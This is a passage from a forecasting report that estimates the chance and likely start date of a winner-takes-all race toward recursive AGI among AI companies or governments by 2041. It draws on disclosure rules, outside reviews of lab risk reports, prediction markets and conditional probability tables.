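| Proposed US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Access to code, data and models if officials ask for them | A way to learn which internal models exist, and enforcement if a company never releases them |

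Both state laws require companies to assess risks before they use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Each company also decides for itself when it has changed a model enough to require new disclosures. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then modifies every day in February. By March it could be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to report.

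The required summaries cover catastrophic risk rather than the speed of research. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either cover internal research poorly or don't specify which indicators to report. A company could therefore comply without disclosing what share of its experiments AI runs or how many of its chips run AI researchers, which are two of the most useful signs in the table.

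### What outsiders cannot see, and how late they might learn

Outsiders can't directly see how good a company's best internal model is, how the company divides its chips, or what its executives privately believe about the prize. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think independent groups could estimate staff numbers and the division of compute from public sources. But a company could reassign chips from serving customers to research without changing its buildings or electricity use.

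AI progress can accelerate without any sign of it in public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that Anthropic's progress appears to speed up only when its unreleased models are included, so anyone tracking only its released models would have missed the main evidence.

Even a cooperative company's reports can reach the public late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low. The review appeared 16 weeks later, on 5 November. If research had been moving ten times faster, those 16 weeks would have contained about three years of progress at today's pace. An earlier check also took months, with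 METR (2026) judging in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

Outside reviewers also can't publish everything they learn. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended removing evidence from METR's November report but accepted that this made the report harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). So the best evidence of how close a company is to recursive AGI may be the last to be published.

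Even with the quarterly summaries required by state law, officials might not hear for three months that a company had automated most of its research, if it did so just after a reporting period began. Rivals might not hear at all. Officials would learn of a serious incident sooner, but successful automation need not cause one.

Outsiders could take even longer to learn the truth about a secret state programme. During the Second World War, the German army concluded that an atomic bomb could not be ready in time, but it was nearly three years before the Americans discovered that Germany had none.

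## How can a probability and a date be estimated?

The chance of a single race by the end of 2041 is about 22%, and if one happens, it is about as likely to start before mid-2030 as after. Both figures are judgements, made by dividing the event into four steps, estimating how likely each is once the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying those probabilities.

1. Expectation: leading competitors come to expect recursive AGI soon, say within five years.
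2. Belief: given that, at least two of them come to believe that the first to succeed wins everything.
3. Commitment: given both, at least two give up something they want in order to pursue it.
4. Recognition: given all three, governments, rivals and specialists openly recognise the race before restraint takes hold.

### Why the steps must be conditional

The same events drive all four steps, so each step's probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI research will accelerate sharply. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if it does and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Each step's average chance is therefore 60%, and multiplying the four averages gives 13%. The correct answer is 33%, the average of 0.9⁴ (66%) and 0.3⁴ (1%).

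The forecaster can get the same answer by estimating how likely each step is if the earlier steps have happened. The first step has a 60% chance. If it happens, research has probably accelerated, so the second step has a 75% chance, the third 84% and the fourth 88%. Multiplying these gives a 33% chance that all four happen.

For example, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's November estimate of Anthropic's acceleration as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner and moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. A forecaster who updated only the expected date of automation would miss the effect on the probability of an intelligence explosion.

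Other links between the steps lower the probability. A company that believes in the prize has a reason to hide its work, which delays recognition. A government that expects an intelligence explosion may fear it enough to seek a treaty.

A longer list of steps also tends to produce a lower estimate, because forecasters rarely feel sure enough of a step to give it 99%. Adding six steps at 90% each would cut any estimate nearly in half.

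### Direct forecasts of political events

Forecasting sites and workshops have asked about several events that resemble parts of the race. None of these questions forecasts the race itself.

**A national AGI project.** In late October 2026, Metaculus users' median date for a "Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI" was February 2028. The middle half of their forecast ran from July 2026 to July 2033, so about a quarter of their probability was on dates that had already passed without such a project. If we remove that quarter and spread the rest evenly between the published dates, the median moves to about late 2030. In a December 2024 version of Metaculus' *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?*, users also gave an 18.5% chance that it would come after 2049 or never.

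Manifold, a site where people bet play money, had a stricter version. Its market *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* stood at 40% in December 2024. It resolves "yes" only if the US government moves at least 200 researchers to a secure location, the project is "primarily in the domain of national security", and a trillion-dollar computing cluster is built. A government that did all this would clearly be giving up other things for AGI. But either question could resolve "yes" with only one country taking part, even if that country didn't think second place was worthless.

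**Government control of a laboratory.** *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, reports a survey of six professional forecasters and five policy experts. They were asked how likely a US government-led project was to build and acquire the first "AIR-10", the paper's term for a specified level of advanced AI. Assuming that AIR-10 first appears in the United States by 2035, the average answer was 34%, with a 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The participants thought a government-led consortium was the most likely route, at 14%, and gave nationalisation of a private company 4%. Metaculus users gave an 11% chance that the first AGI would come from a government project in any country.

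Manifold's traders thought nationalisation much more likely. In January 2025 they gave a 42% chance that the United States would nationalise a top AI laboratory by 2030, but only 44% that the United States or Britain would nationalise any frontier laboratory by 2035. The second should be considerably more likely than the first, so these prices deserve little weight. The criteria are more useful. Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* excludes a relationship "only similar to that between the government and military contractors", which agrees with the four-part test. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Trump favoured partial public ownership in June 2026. That would count as nationalisation only if it let the government direct the company's research.

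**An agreement between the United States and China.** In November 2025, users of Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) gave a 17% chance of a treaty by 2030, 26% by 2035 and 36% by 2040. A treaty that "controls or monitors AI development" would count, even if it only monitored development and so would not be restraint under the test. In January 2025, users had given 35%, 59% and 71% for nearly the same dates on Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be signed*. Some gap makes sense because presidents can sign treaties that never take effect, but only 19 people had forecast the second question.

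Two narrower questions concern something closer to real restraint. In June 2026, Metaculus users gave a 9% chance that the two countries would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. Nine traders on Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* put the chance at 23% by the end of 2033. That question requires "serious enforcement mechanisms, not merely voluntary guidelines", so a moratorium that met its terms would probably count as restraint.

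**Aggression over AI.** The market *AI Warning Signs* gave a 59% chance that, before 2030, a state would attack or threaten to attack another "explicitly due to" the target's advances in AI. Such an attack or threat would be good evidence of fear, but it could happen even in a limited race, since a threat over cyber weapons would count.

### A race among companies

All the inputs in this table are judgements. The last column shows the final probability as each input moves from low to high while the others stay at their middle values.

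| Step, given the earlier ones | Low | Middle | High | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 85% | 95% | 99% | 16–19% |
| Belief | 20% | 40% | 65% | 9–29% |
| Commitment | 70% | 85% | 95% | 15–20% |
| Recognition before restraint | 35% | 55% | 75% | 11–24% |
| **All four** | **4%** | **18%** | **46%** | |

**Expectation** is almost certain because OpenAI and Anthropic are already trying to automate AI research. The low figure allows for a long stall in which both companies lose confidence.

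**Belief** that the race is winner-takes-all is much less certain. Some company leaders fear that a rival with AGI could dominate, and they have 15 years to act on that fear. But no American developer is known to have made a sacrifice that only that belief would explain. Leads have also been short, and customers switch easily. The high figure would be reasonable if research accelerated so much that a lead of a few months kept growing.

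A company that held the belief would very probably make the **commitment**, since OpenAI and Anthropic already devote scarce chips to automating research. But it might lack the money, or decide that the danger of losing control outweighs the benefit of winning.

**Recognition** could fail if the companies kept their best systems secret, if outsiders went on treating the contest as ordinary commerce, if a law imposed a binding limit first, or if one company won before anyone understood what was happening. But leaks, share prospectuses and outside assessors make it hard for companies to race in secret for long, so the middle figure is slightly above half.

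Companies' belief in the prize moves the probability most, by 20 percentage points. Its true effect is larger, because new evidence that made companies believe in the prize would probably also make them commit more. Better forecasts of when AI will automate research could move the probability by only three points, though they get most of the attention.

### A race among states

| Step, given the earlier ones | Low | Middle | High | Effect on the result |
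|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 55% | 75% | 90% | 7–12% |
| Belief | 20% | 40% | 60% | 5–15% |
| Commitment | 20% | 50% | 75% | 4–15% |
| Recognition before restraint | 45% | 65% | 80% | 7–12% |
| **All four** | **1%** | **10%** | **32%** | |

Governments are less likely than companies to expect recursive AGI soon, because officials hear about progress later and change with elections. The middle estimate is still 75%, because most forecasts put automated AI research well before 2041 and the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal has already discussed an intelligence explosion.

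The evidence that governments believe the race is winner-takes-all is mixed. Trump's slogans are vague, his advisers mostly talk about market share, and China limits imports of chips it would need for a race. But views in Washington changed quickly under Biden and could again. Nuclear deterrence should make governments doubt that they could win everything with AI, although some may not find that argument reassuring.

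This result is most sensitive to the estimate for commitment, followed closely by the one for belief. Money is a smaller obstacle to commitment than getting a government to take charge. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculated that a national project could carry out a training run by the end of 2027 that the industry might otherwise reach around 2030. The project's annual cost would be a smaller share of the economy than NASA's was during Apollo. *Soft Nationalization* argues that comparisons with the Manhattan Project are unrealistic, because the AI industry has over $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. It expects Washington to gain control gradually through policy instead. Forecasts of a US-led project support a middling figure for commitment, but they cover only one of the two governments that would have to commit.

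A national programme large enough to meet the test would be hard to hide for long, so it is more likely to be recognised than a company's effort. Restraint between the US and Chinese governments is also weak. They announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI in November, but it appears in no written statement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a much stronger treaty but concedes that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

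### Combining the two

Adding 18% and 10% would count some futures twice, because a race among companies could draw in their governments. If states would also be racing in 35% of the futures in which companies race, the overlap is about 6%, and the chance of at least one race is 21%. A contest between one company and another country's state programme would also meet the test and might add one percentage point, making 22%.

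Setting the belief input low for both companies and states reduces the estimate to about 11%, and setting it high raises the estimate to about 35%. A range of 10% to 40% also allows for errors in the other inputs, but excludes the extremes in which every input is low or every input is high.

The 22% estimate is somewhat higher than the 17% that the rule of succession gave for the four historical cases, and far higher than the 4% it gave when other general-purpose technologies were included. It should be higher, because companies are already automating their own research and none of those earlier technologies could design its successor. But a forecaster who distrusts such detailed reasoning could reasonably choose an estimate closer to 10%.

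### From a probability to a date

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already. With a constant rate *h*, the chance that no race has begun after 15 years is (1 − *h*)¹⁵. If the chance that a race begins by the end of 2041 is 22%, then (1 − *h*)¹⁵ is 78%, and *h* is about 1.6% a year.

A constant rate is unrealistic if competitors will face the decision mainly when automated AI research seems close. Most recent forecasts put automated AI research between 2027 and 2030, and some crowd forecasts have moved earlier, towards that range. Between July and October 2026, Metaculus's median for the first general AI system moved from October 2032 to November 2030.

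A front-loaded curve can keep the total at 22% but put more of it in those years. The one below uses annual rates of 2% in 2027, 4% in 2028 and 2029, 3% in 2030, 2% in 2031 and 2032, and about 0.8% after that. The 2027 rate is fairly low because recognition takes time even if Lifland and colleagues are right about when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| By the end of | Chance that a race has begun, constant rate | Chance that a race has begun, front-loaded |
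|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2% | 2% |
| 2028 | 3% | 6% |
| 2030 | 6% | 12% |
| 2032 | 9% | 16% |
| 2035 | 14% | 18% |
| 2038 | 18% | 20% |
| 2041 | 22% | 22% |

If a race happens by 2041, its median starting date is early 2034 with the constant rate and mid-2030 with the front-loaded one. In the front-loaded case, the middle half of the starting dates runs from late 2028 to late 2033. Without the assumption that a race happens, there is no median date, because it probably won't happen by 2041.

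The shape of the curve depends on forecasts that can change quickly. Kokotajlo (2026) reports in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Lifland's median for an automated coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 in one April 2026 update. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz advises being ready for the possibility that things still look mostly normal in 2029. If the curve peaked three years later, with a rate of 1% a year until then, the median start would move to about August 2032.

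If no race has begun by the end of 2030, the chance of one by the end of 2041 falls to 11% on the front-loaded curve but only to 17% with the constant rate. The front-loaded curve falls further because it puts more of the probability in the early years.

The earlier a race begins, the less time there is for diplomacy. *How long will reaching a Risk Awareness Moment and CHARTS* cites a forecast by the researcher Oliver Guest that a US-China agreement would take about four years to negotiate after policy elites in both countries recognise the risk, though it also suggests that one or two years might be enough. If they recognised the risk at the end of 2027, a four-year negotiation would finish at the end of 2031. By then, 64% of the races would have begun on the front-loaded curve, compared with 36% at the constant rate. A two-year negotiation would finish at the end of 2029, when 44% would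 have begun on the front-loaded curve.

### Probabilities for the four outcomes

A workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, also described four possible states of the world, in 2030, and asked forecasters and experts about them. This report's four outcomes cover a longer period.

| Outcome | Central estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Single race | 22% | 10–40% |
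| Limited races | 38% | 25–50% |
| Incremental competition | 25% | 12–40% |
| Restraint | 15% | 5–30% |
| **Total** | **100%** | |

The estimate for restraint starts from the 36% chance of a US-China treaty by 2040. If a third of such treaties set binding limits on automated research and lasted until the end of 2041, the chance of restraint by treaty would be 12%. Without a treaty, national laws binding at least two companies might add five points. About two points then move from restraint to the single race, to account for futures in which the race came before the limits.

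That leaves 63% for the other two outcomes. Limited races get the larger share because contests over chips and cyber operations are already under way and neither depends on a belief in AGI. But the classification is based on the situation at the end of 2041, and by then chips may be plentiful and defenders may have caught up with attackers. The outcome would then count as incremental competition, so the split between limited races and incremental competition is the least certain part of the table.
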